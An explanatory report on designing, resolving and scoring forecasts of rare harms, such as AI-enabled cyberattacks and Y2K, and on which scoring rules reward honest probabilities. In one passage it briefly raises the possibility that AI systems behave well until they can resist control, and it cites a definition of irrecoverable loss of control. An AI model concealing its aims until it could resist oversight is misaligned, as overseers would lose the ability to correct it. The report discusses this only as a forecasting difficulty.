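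The $10 billion threshold is roughly the White House's estimate of the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017. The specialists get an extra year because victims take months to work out their losses. The condition about AI agents is the weakest part of the forecast, since investigators may never learn how the attackers worked. A second forecast, covering any attack of that size whether or not AI played a part, would be easier to settle, and readers could compare it with how often such attacks happened before AI agents existed.

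A single forecast of a rare event gives little evidence of its author's accuracy for years, so it is better to publish a set of forecasts. The probabilities here are invented.

| Loss from one AI-enabled attack | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | 12% | 25% | 55% |
| At least $10 billion | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| At least $100 billion | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

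A probability can't fall as the deadline gets later or rise as the loss gets bigger, so some mistakes can be found before any deadline passes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend checks like these for extreme events, because people may mistakenly give a war within three years a lower probability than a war in one of those years. The top row provides an early test, because someone who gave a 90% chance of a $1 billion attack by the end of 2028 should lose most of their credibility if none has happened by then. Deaths need a separate table, because an attack on hospitals could kill many people while causing little financial loss.

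### Questions that went wrong

Even a question with a date, a threshold and a named source can become impossible to resolve. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, a system that scored "High" or above for persuasion before the company added safeguards. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules for dangerous capabilities. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with through other policies. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk. AI had become no less persuasive, but the organisers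 had to void the question because OpenAI had dropped the category.

The organisers handled the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differently. In *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), published in May, they expected to void it too, because OpenAI had redefined that category. By the end of the year they had settled it as a yes, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Both rulings are defensible, since OpenAI's new rules kept biological weapons but dropped persuasion. But forecasters couldn't have known in advance how the organisers would rule. Question writers can avoid this problem by copying OpenAI's definition of "High" into the question and naming people who will apply it if the company stops doing so.

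The people who judge a warning should have no stake in the result. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he ruled on the 2025 questions. Three of his colleagues competed under their own names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Nothing suggests that he favoured them, but a scheme that pays prizes should use an outside judge.

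Settling a question by what a company reports about itself is also risky. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. A low probability could therefore mean that the respondent expected models to score poorly or expected companies not to publish high scores. Starting values can also mislead. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 35%, when a US government institute had already recorded 45%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that on another question she mistook "annualized revenue" (December's revenue times twelve) for the year's total.

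The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey of several hundred specialists. In 2025 its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The organisers then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked how the panel would vote, not how likely each scenario was.

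Suppose an expert thinks the chance of rapid progress is 10%. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her estimate of the share of the panel that will choose it is therefore 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or about 23%. A colleague who thinks the chance of rapid progress is 23%, and trusts the whole panel to recognise it, would give the same answer. Readers of election forecasts can also confuse a share with a probability, because a candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. *Projecting Confidence* (2021), a study of election coverage, reports that voters judge how close a race is differently when they see a probability of winning instead of a share of the vote.

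The organisers corrected the report after critics pointed out the mistake. But at least one experienced forecaster had misread the question when answering it, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures. The organisers chose their wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. They could have asked for both numbers, using the direct probability to learn what experts believe and the predicted vote share to score them. The slowest scenario they offered, "slow", also included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less had to choose it anyway.

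### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

Most people who give a warning want others to act on it, but if others do, the warning may look wrong. In the earlier example of a company with 100 software releases, the informed dissenter gave each of the 20 risky releases a 20% chance of a breach. The company protected all 20 and none had a breach. Someone who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes would think the dissenter had exaggerated, because 20 unprotected releases with that level of risk would have only about a 1% chance of all avoiding a breach.

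The company could preserve some evidence by choosing five of the risky releases at random and leaving them unprotected. Each would cost it 2 units on average instead of 1, so the experiment would add about 5 units to its costs, with about a two-in-three chance of at least one breach. Nobody should do this when a single loss could be ruinous.

The best-known case of this problem is the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Officials and consultants warned that power, banking and transport could fail. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs and preparations, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing serious happened. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin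 argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted. Both had taken sides beforehand, the committee by pressing for repairs and Quiggin by writing sceptical newspaper articles.

A quiet 1 January 2000 in the United States fits both the view that repairs prevented failures and the view that the danger was exaggerated. Countries that did little to prepare are more informative. In March 1999 the US Senate's Y2K committee forecast no major or long-term breakdown at home but more serious trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a summary of the committee's report. The trouble abroad didn't come. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to stay away, but Italy had no serious failures.

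The committee suggested that countries which started late had learned from others, made more repairs in the last two months than anyone noticed, or turned their computers' clocks back. Quiggin replies that if Italy could get by so cheaply, Australia should have copied it. His reply supports the view that most of the spending was unnecessary. It doesn't show that repairs to critical systems were unnecessary, because Italy made some of those, and Quiggin himself accepts that a few such systems needed them.

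Two numerical forecasts could have changed minds before 1 January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Gartner, a consultancy that sold advice on the problem, estimated that 35% of all failures would come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. Quiggin notes that nobody reported a critical failure that year, and concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That goes slightly too far, because if two critical failures had been expected in 2000, about one would have been expected in 1999, and there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. But the lack of reported critical failures in 1999 did make hundreds in 2000 very unlikely.

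Settling a Y2K forecast would have been difficult too. The government centre that monitored the changeover used a sensible scale of severity, rating each sector green, yellow or red. But the committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some there. Companies and governments had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed.

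Quiggin also points to a one-sided incentive. Someone who called for full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing happened, while someone who advised fixing faults as they appeared risked being blamed for any breakdown. Twenty-five years later, he recalled in *Y2K* that everyone had claimed victory and that sceptics like him had won "vindication, but no credit".

### Forecasts with and without a safeguard

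People who give warnings can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one for what happens if preventive action is taken and one for what happens if it isn't. Before Y2K, to use invented numbers, an official might have said that a country with no repair programme by January 1999 had a 20% chance of losing power, telephones or banking for more than a day, and that a country with one had a 2% chance. If ten countries had no programme and none of them suffered such a failure, the 20% would look doubtful. If it were correct and the risks were independent, there would be only about a one in ten chance of seeing no failures. Successful repairs in other countries would not explain the result.

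The cyberattack forecast can work the same way. Suppose the safeguard is a law, in force by the end of 2027, that requires outside testing of the most capable AI models before release. The forecaster gives a $10 billion attack by the end of 2028 a 10% chance without the law and a 4% chance with it. If the law has an even chance of passing, the average is 7%, which matches the table. If it passes, the organisers score the 4% and void the 10%, so the absence of an attack doesn't count against the forecaster's estimate of the risk without the law.

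But nobody ever sees both outcomes, so no event can show whether the gap between the two numbers, here 6 points, is right. Policymakers most want to know that gap. A forecaster who is sure that the law will pass can also forecast 60% for the case where it doesn't, without risking their score. Organisers can catch this only where many companies or countries face the same choice and some decline the safeguard.

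Accurate conditional forecasts can mislead readers about cause and effect. Suppose, in another invented case, that the danger is equally likely to be high or low, and that the safeguard halves the chance of an attack either way. When the danger is high, the chance is 16% without the safeguard and 8% with it. When the danger is low, the chances are 2% and 1%. Legislators adopt the safeguard nine times out of ten when the danger is high and one time out of ten when it is low. An accurate forecaster should put the chance of an attack at 7.3% if they adopt the safeguard and 3.4% if they don't. A careless reader would conclude that the safeguard doubles the risk.

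Karger and colleagues make the same point with a carbon tax that works well but looks useless because governments adopt it only once Florida is under water. They would ask forecasters what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters then don't have to guess when and why politicians will act, but the forecast can't be checked because no government will adopt the policy immediately. Karger and colleagues accept this, and propose to judge such forecasts by how well one skilled group predicts another's answers.

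### Dangers without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has long declined to say when he expects superintelligent AI to arrive, though he is confident that it would be disastrous. The two views are consistent, because it can be easier to see where a process leads than how fast it will get there. Seismologists can't predict when the next large earthquake will happen either, but they do publish the chance of one in a given region over the next thirty years.

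Anyone with a view about the long run can do the same. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a disaster will come within thirty years but has no idea when. If the risk is the same every year, that means a 7.4% chance in each year, provided the disaster hasn't already happened. There would then be a 46% chance of no disaster in the first ten years, so ten quiet years would prove little. Someone who thinks the risk will grow as AI improves can start lower and raise the number each year.

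Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by then. She published these numbers partly because some people treat anyone worried about AI as having predicted immediate doom. She defined loss of control as AI systems acting outside the control of any person or organisation and being able to withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to stop them. Her test for automated research is whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. This is harder to apply, because no company is likely to try it.

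People who won't give even yearly numbers can say what would change their minds. Someone who says that bad news would increase their worry but that nothing would reduce it is contradicting themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 7% chance to a $10 billion attack by the end of 2028, and would raise that forecast to 22% if a $1 billion attack came by the end of 2027. If she gives the earlier attack a 12% chance, she must lower her forecast to about 5% if it doesn't come. Karger and colleagues recommend "adversarial collaborations", in which opponents agree beforehand on the evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one among 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity in the next century.

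None of this captures a danger that arrives without smaller versions first. If AI systems behave well until they are able to resist control, as some of the people most worried about them expect, years of good behaviour are only weak evidence of safety. People who expect this can still name indirect evidence that would lower their estimate of the risk, such as a reliable way of reading a model's goals. A set of named events also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Organisers can add a broader question, such as whether any accident involving AI will kill more than 1,000 people, though it will be harder to settle.

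### What is easy to settle and what matters

Anyone can settle a question about next year's score on a hacking test, but the answer is weak evidence about whether hospitals will lose power. The bottom row of the cyberattack table matters most and will take longest to test. Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend a mixture of questions. They suggest forecasting groups of early indicators, each closely related to the distant danger but only loosely related to one another, so that each adds new information.

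To choose the indicators, they ask skilled forecasters for the probability of the distant event, first assuming that the indicator happens and then assuming that it doesn't. They combine the answers into an "evidence ratio":

evidence ratio = (gap between the two average forecasts) / (average spread of forecasts within each case)

The full formula uses the absolute value of the gap and adds a small constant to the denominator. Suppose forecasters on average give the $10 billion attack a 22% chance if a $1 billion attack comes first and a 5% chance if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 points. The ratio is the 17-point gap divided by the average standard deviation of 4 points, or about 4. The ratio for the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series would be close to zero, because the result wouldn't change anyone's forecast.

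A good indicator must also have a reasonable chance of happening. Karger and colleagues note that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but is so unlikely that watching for it is almost useless. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but barely change the risk. Karger and colleagues want indicators that are more likely than the attack and change the risk more than the skirmishes.

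The ratio measures what forecasters think is informative, so a group that shares a mistaken theory can give a useless indicator a high score. Karger and colleagues admit that nobody knows how quickly the link between early indicators and distant outcomes fades. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems used to track whether AI could automate AI research. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do real research.

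A scheme that pays out every year will tend to fill up with questions about test scores, because they cause the fewest disputes. Organisers should decide at the start what share of questions will be about actual harm, and pay for a panel to settle the difficult ones.

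## Choosing a scoring rule

Once the deadline for a warning has passed, organisers need a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Forecasters soon learn what the formula rewards, and some sensible-looking formulas reward them for publishing probabilities they don't believe. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

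Two strictly proper rules are the most widely used. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 10% scores 0.105 if the event doesn't happen, because the forecaster gave that outcome 90%, and 2.303 if it does.

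For both scores, lower is better and 0 is perfect. Some forecasting websites use other scales. The Brier scores in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* are twice as large, because the site adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* reverses the sign of the logarithmic score, so higher is better there.

### Why honesty pays under some formulas

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Her expected Brier score is

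p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if her report q equals her belief p, so the rule is strictly proper. If she believes 10% and reports 30%, she adds a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, to her expected score.

Her expected logarithmic score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

As q rises, the expected score changes at the rate (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. This rate is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p.

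Now suppose the organisers don't square the gap. A forecaster loses 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't, so she expects to lose

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

A linear score penalizes a forecaster by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she thinks the harm's probability is below 50%, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 0%. If she thinks it is above 50%, she does so by reporting 100%. Someone who thinks a harm has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.18 if she reports 10% and 0.10 if she reports 0%. A linear score would therefore discourage almost everyone who thinks a harm is unlikely but possible from warning about it.

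Metaculus illustrates the problem with linear scoring using a fair die. A forecaster who knows that the chance of a six is 17% averages 0.72 points by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, where higher scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a score three researchers proposed in 1999 for weather forecasts resembles the linear score and is not proper either.

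### How to make more proper rules

Every strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule. Draw a curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards all the way, like a hanging chain. When a forecaster reports q, draw the straight line that touches the curve at q. If the event happens, pay her the height of that line at 1, and if it doesn't, the height at 0:

reward if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

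reward if it doesn't = G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. If she believes p, the reward she expects is the height of the line at p. A line that touches a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere else, so her best line is the one that touches the curve at p, which she gets by reporting p. The curve G(q) = −q(1 − q) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the logarithmic score.

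Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from a curve of this kind, apart from some technical exceptions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result to work by McCarthy in 1956. The statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it for outcomes of almost any type, including quantities such as temperature.

A curve that is convex but has straight stretches gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. One example is counting right and wrong calls, with any forecast above 50% treated as a "yes". Lying never raises a forecaster's expected score, but someone who believes the probability is 1% can say 49% without lowering theirs. Such a count is useless for rare harms, because hardly any honest forecast of one will be above 50%.

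### One hundred questions

Suppose four people forecast the same 100 events, ten of which happen. The consensus follower says 10% for every event, and the alarmist says 60%. The informed dissenter says 40% for 20 of the events, 8 of which happen, and 2.5% for the other 80, 2 of which happen. The fourth person always says 0%.

| Forecaster | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
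| Consensus follower | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| Informed dissenter | 0.0675 | 0.228 |
| Alarmist | 0.3400 | 0.876 |
| Always 0% | 0.1000 | infinite |

The dissenter's Brier score was 0.0675 per question, or 6.75 over all 100. She gave 40% to 20 of the questions. The 8 events that happened added 0.36 each to her total and the 12 that didn't added 0.16 each, for 4.8 in all. On the other 80 questions, the 2 events that happened added about 0.95 each and the 78 that didn't added 0.000625 each, for 1.95 in all. If the organisers had counted right and wrong calls instead, the dissenter, the follower and the person who always said 0% would have tied at 90 right out of 100.

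A well-known formula splits the Brier score into the two qualities from the beginning of this report, calibration and discrimination, plus a part that depends only on the base rate. Let f be a probability the forecaster used, o the share of events that happened among the questions given that probability, and s the share that happened overall. Then

mean Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − s)² + s(1 − s),

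where the averages run over all the questions.

| Forecaster | Calibration part (lower is better) | Discrimination part (higher is better) | Base-rate part | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus follower | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0900 |
| Informed dissenter | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Alarmist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.3400 |
| Always 0% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |

The alarmist's calibration part is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. The dissenter's discrimination part is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225, which is her entire lead over the consensus follower. The others score zero on discrimination because they never vary their forecasts.

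If a forecaster never uses the same probability twice, o is always 0 or 1, and the discrimination part is at its maximum however little the forecaster knows. Organisers therefore have to group similar forecasts first. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the dissenter's 100 forecasts would typically get a calibration part of about 0.003 by chance, because exactly 8 of 20 events will seldom happen even if each has a 40% probability.

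Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the standard formulas for splitting the Brier score into parts suit repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain, and not a mixture of topics. Suppose 50 questions ask whether an AI model will break a test record, which happens 45 times, and another 50 ask about a serious security breach, which happens once. Someone who gives 90% to every record and 2% to every breach gets 0.19 out of a possible 0.25 for the discrimination part of the score. That would suggest great skill even though this forecaster can't tell one breach question from another. The organisers should calculate the parts separately for each topic.

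Averaging scores also rewards people for skipping hard questions, even under a proper rule. If the dissenter can choose which questions to answer, she gets a better average by skipping the 20 on which she has a warning to give. A 40% forecast scores 0.16 at best, which is worse than her average of 0.0675. On the 80 easy questions alone she would average 0.024. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves the general result and suggests either requiring everyone to answer every question or filling gaps with the consensus forecast.

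### The price of always saying "no"

The person who always said 0% missed all ten events and still came within 0.01 of the consensus follower on the Brier score. That gap is the square of the base rate, so it shrinks quickly as events get rarer. If one event in a hundred happens, always saying 0% scores only 0.0001 per question worse than giving the correct base rate. Someone who overreacts and says 10% when the consensus is 1% scores 0.0081 worse, which is 81 times the gap.

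Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes people who are nearly always right because they always predict that nothing unusual will happen. One is a futurist who dismisses every predicted upheaval and has the best Brier score of all, though a rock with "nothing ever changes" carved on it would make the same predictions. In another story, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen punishes honest vulcanologists when they raise false alarms, while members of a cult always tell her that the volcano is not erupting. When it erupts after five hundred years, only cultists are left as advisers.

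Under a proper rule, a calibrated forecaster would eventually overtake Alexander's futurist, as the consensus follower has done in the table. But that can happen only after some of the rare events occur, and a volcano with a 0.1% chance of erupting each year has a 61% chance of staying quiet for five hundred years. During that time nobody can beat the cult's perfect score of 0. When the volcano erupts, a cultist scores 1 for that year and a vulcanologist who gave the correct 0.1% scores 0.998. The Brier score hardly separates them, even though the cultist had declared the eruption impossible.

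### Brier or logarithmic score for rare disasters

The logarithmic score penalizes understating a small risk much more than the Brier score does. Suppose the informed dissenter had said 0.1% instead of 2.5% on her 80 quieter questions, understating the risk twenty-five-fold. Her mean Brier score would have worsened only from 0.0675 to 0.0680. Her logarithmic score would have worsened from 0.228 to 0.274, erasing nearly half her lead over the consensus follower.

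This sensitivity makes it quicker to find out who is right about small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of harm is 1% on each of 300 independent questions, and one person forecasts 1% while another forecasts 0.01%. Under the Brier score, the person who says 0.01% will finish ahead about 20% of the time, because the accurate forecaster needs at least two events to win. Under the logarithmic score one event is enough, so the person who says 0.01% finishes ahead only 5% of the time.

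The drawback of the logarithmic score is that its penalty has no upper limit. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, their average becomes infinite, and no later success can lower it. Metaculus therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Under that limit, the person who always says "no" in the 100-question example would score 0.692, more than twice the consensus follower's 0.325 but still better than the alarmist's 0.876. The limit also prevents someone who thinks a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance from saying so. For extreme harms, the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% may decide whether a precaution is justified.

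Large penalties also make the score depend more on mistakes by the organisers. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and the organisers wrongly rule that it happened. Under the logarithmic score she loses 6.9 points, as much as the dissenter lost on 30 average questions. Under the Brier score she loses 0.998, as much as the dissenter lost on about 15. A careful forecaster will allow for such mistakes. If the organisers get one ruling in 200 wrong, she should never go much below 0.5%, however unlikely she thinks the event is, so her forecasts of very rare harms will mostly reflect how far she trusts the organisers.

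Forecasters dislike even the Brier score's milder penalties. BenRoesch, a developer at the forecasting-platform company Cultivate Labs, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that users often complain that it penalises misses more than it rewards hits. The company had discussed the *spherical* rule, which is also bounded and strictly proper, but had not adopted it. Switching to another proper rule would not remove the cause of the complaint. Under any smooth proper rule, a forecaster who raises her estimate slightly from 10% must gain nine times as much if the event happens as she loses if it doesn't. Otherwise, someone who believes the probability is 10% could expect a better score by reporting a different number.

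For a set of questions about rare harms, with clear criteria and outside judges, the logarithmic score with a published limit is the better choice. If the questions are mixed or the rulings are likely to cause disputes, the Brier score is safer. Organisers can easily calculate both. If the two scores rank people differently, a few extreme forecasts are usually responsible, and the organisers should look at those before awarding prizes.

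### Scoring the forecasts that change decisions

Neither score was designed for people who have to decide whether to act on a warning. In the earlier wolf example, the villagers should act when the probability exceeds C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that nearly every proper rule for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted total of the losses suffered by people who act at different thresholds.

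Take someone who stands to lose 1 and can prevent the loss by spending c. He acts when the forecast is above c. If he fails to act and the disaster comes, he loses 1 when he could have spent c, so the forecast has cost him 1 − c. If he acts and nothing happens, it has cost him c. Give each threshold a weight w(c) and add up the losses:

penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to 1

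penalty if it doesn't = ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q

If every threshold has the same weight, 2, the penalty for a forecast probability q is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't, which is the Brier score. If the weight at each threshold c is 1/[c(1 − c)], the penalties are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic score.

This explains why the Brier score penalises people who always say "no" so lightly. It gives half its weight to users who would act only if the harm were more likely than not, and only 1% to users who would act on a probability below 1%. The logarithmic score gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% nearly three times as much weight as those between 40% and 60%, while the Brier score gives the lower range about one twenty-second as much weight as the higher one.

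Organisers who know which decisions the forecasts will inform can choose the weights themselves. A regulator might have precautions that each become worth taking at some probability between 1% and 20%, and so give equal weight to thresholds in that range and none to the rest. The table shows the average loss per question over the 100 questions for this weighting and for one that stops at 10%. An unprevented disaster counts as a loss of 1.

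| Forecaster | Thresholds from 1% to 20% | Thresholds from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus follower | 0.0682 | 0.0495 |
| Informed dissenter | 0.0300 | 0.0245 |
| Alarmist | 0.0945 | 0.0495 |
| Always 0% | 0.0895 | 0.0945 |

The dissenter scores best with either range. With the wider range, the alarmist and the person who always says "no" do about equally badly, whereas under the Brier score the alarmist did more than three times worse. With the narrower range, the alarmist ties with the consensus follower because both prompt every user to act every time. That is better than never acting when the harm happens one time in ten.

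Rules of this kind are proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% expects the same score from reporting 90%, because both are above every threshold that counts. Adding a small share of the ordinary Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to report 40%, since the sum of a proper rule and a strictly proper one is strictly proper.

According to Gneiting and Raftery, the decision analyst Robert Winkler argued that rules which treat "yes" and "no" symmetrically do not always reward skill appropriately. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects her worst result when she says 50%. But for a harm that happens one time in ten, 50% is a striking claim, while 10% adds nothing to the base rate. An *asymmetric* rule can instead make her expected reward lowest at the base rate. One such rule subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from that of someone who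 always gives the base rate s, then divides the result by (1 − s)² if her forecast is at or above s, and by s² if it is below.

Under this rule, a perfect forecast earns 1 and a forecast of the base rate earns 0. Honesty is still the best strategy, because a forecaster who crosses to the wrong side of the base rate expects to earn less than 0. With s at 10%, the informed dissenter averages 0.47 on the 100 questions, the consensus follower 0 and the alarmist −0.31, while the person who always says 0% averages exactly −1. The alarmist comes third, instead of last as under the Brier score. Like the logarithmic score, this rule is sensitive to a single event. If the base rate is 1%, someone who says 0% earns 1 each time nothing happens and loses 199 when the harm occurs.

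### Why organisers must fix the weights in advance

Someone who chose the weights after seeing the outcomes could decide which of the four people to favour. In the table, lowering the top threshold from 20% to 10% moves the alarmist from last place to a tie for second. Publishing the weights beforehand prevents this.

Weights that depend on the outcome do more harm, because they change what forecasters report. Suppose a funder who cares about disasters counts each question ten times if the disaster happens and once if it doesn't. If k is the extra weight, the expected Brier penalty is kp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and the best report is

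q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If k is 10, a person who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 53%. As k grows, the best report approaches 100% whatever the person believes, and it reaches 100% when people are judged only on the disasters that happened.

The distortion can also run the other way. Analysts often publish a *skill score*, which is the share of the reference forecast's penalty that a forecaster avoids. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the reference is 10% and the organisers calculate the ratio on a single question, they divide the forecaster's penalty by 0.81 when the event happens and by 0.01 when it doesn't. The penalty therefore gets 81 times as much weight when the event doesn't happen, and a person who believes 40% gets the best expected score by reporting less than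 1%. The problem shrinks as the ratio includes more independent forecasts, but a scheme with only a handful of questions about disasters shouldn't use a skill score.

### A rule that rewarded alarm

Some well-known forecasting sites used a rule with outcome-dependent weights, apparently without meaning to. On Good Judgment Open, which grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, people can revise their forecasts every day. The site averages a person's daily Brier scores over the days when they had an active forecast, subtracts the crowd's score for the same days, and multiplies the result by the "participation rate", the share of possible days on which the person had a forecast. Subtracting the crowd's score does not change the incentives here, because a single forecaster has almost no control over it.

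The trouble comes when a question closes early because the event has happened. Sempere and Lawsen take a question that is due to run for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens, and if it does, it will happen after two weeks. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards, since by then she knows that it won't happen. If the event happens, the question has lasted only two weeks, so those two weeks are her whole score: (1 − q)². If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, and she scores (2/52)q². Her expected score is

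0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q².

Her expected score is lowest when q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), which is about 74%. Reporting 74% instead of 10% lowers it from 0.081 to 0.026. This is the formula from the previous section with k = 26, because the first two weeks count 26 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't.

The temptation to exaggerate grows as the first period gets shorter. If an event could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, a forecaster who believes it has a 1% chance would get the best expected score by reporting about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% because they mistakenly entered 1 instead of 0.01 in their formula.

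Most warnings are prone to this problem, because a disaster can happen on any day but only the deadline can show that it didn't. The problem arises even when the danger isn't concentrated at the beginning. Suppose a harm has a 7% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely on any day. Four days in, the forecaster's best report under the flawed rule is about 25%. Halfway through, when the remaining chance is 3.6%, the best report is 5%. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question, opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, about whether there would be a nuclear exchange in the following two years. Officials would have badly needed honest probabilities just when forecasters had most to gain by exaggerating.

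There is less evidence that forecasters actually exaggerated for this reason. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The crowd's early probabilities were much higher than the 7% or so given by a simple rule based on his 2,346 days in office. But protesters in Bangkok were demanding his resignation when the question opened, which could also explain the high probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen don't think people were gaming the rule deliberately. They suggest people may absorb a bad incentive without noticing, by treating their scores as feedback.

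The flaw also bears on some of the best-known findings about forecasting. Good Judgment's researchers won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly by *extremising*, which meant averaging many forecasts and pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. The participation rule sometimes rewards this even when it moves the forecast away from the true probability. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and none after that, reporting 75% gives a better (lower) expected score than reporting 60%, at 0.150 against 0.168. Under a proper rule, 75% would do worse, at 0.2625 against 0.24. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that this decided the tournament. They estimate the illegitimate advantage at 10% to 20% at most, while Good Judgment reported that its best forecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

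### Whether the platforms have changed

To fix this, if a year-long question closes after two weeks, those weeks should count for 2/52 of a full score whether or not the event happened. The best report in the example then goes back to 10%. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a change that fixed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated". The site's current rules give a score of zero for every day between an early settlement and the planned closing date, so the outcome can't change how much each day counts. The drawback is that someone who correctly predicts an early event gets a small score, which puzzles new users so often that Metaculus has written an explanation.

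Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw with IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants voted against a correction. It also said that its *superforecasters*, the people it selected for high accuracy, use a private platform with a proper rule. The public site, Good Judgment Open, seems not to have changed. Its rules, updated in June 2024, still multiply by the participation rate, still close a question when the event happens, and mention no adjustment for early closing.

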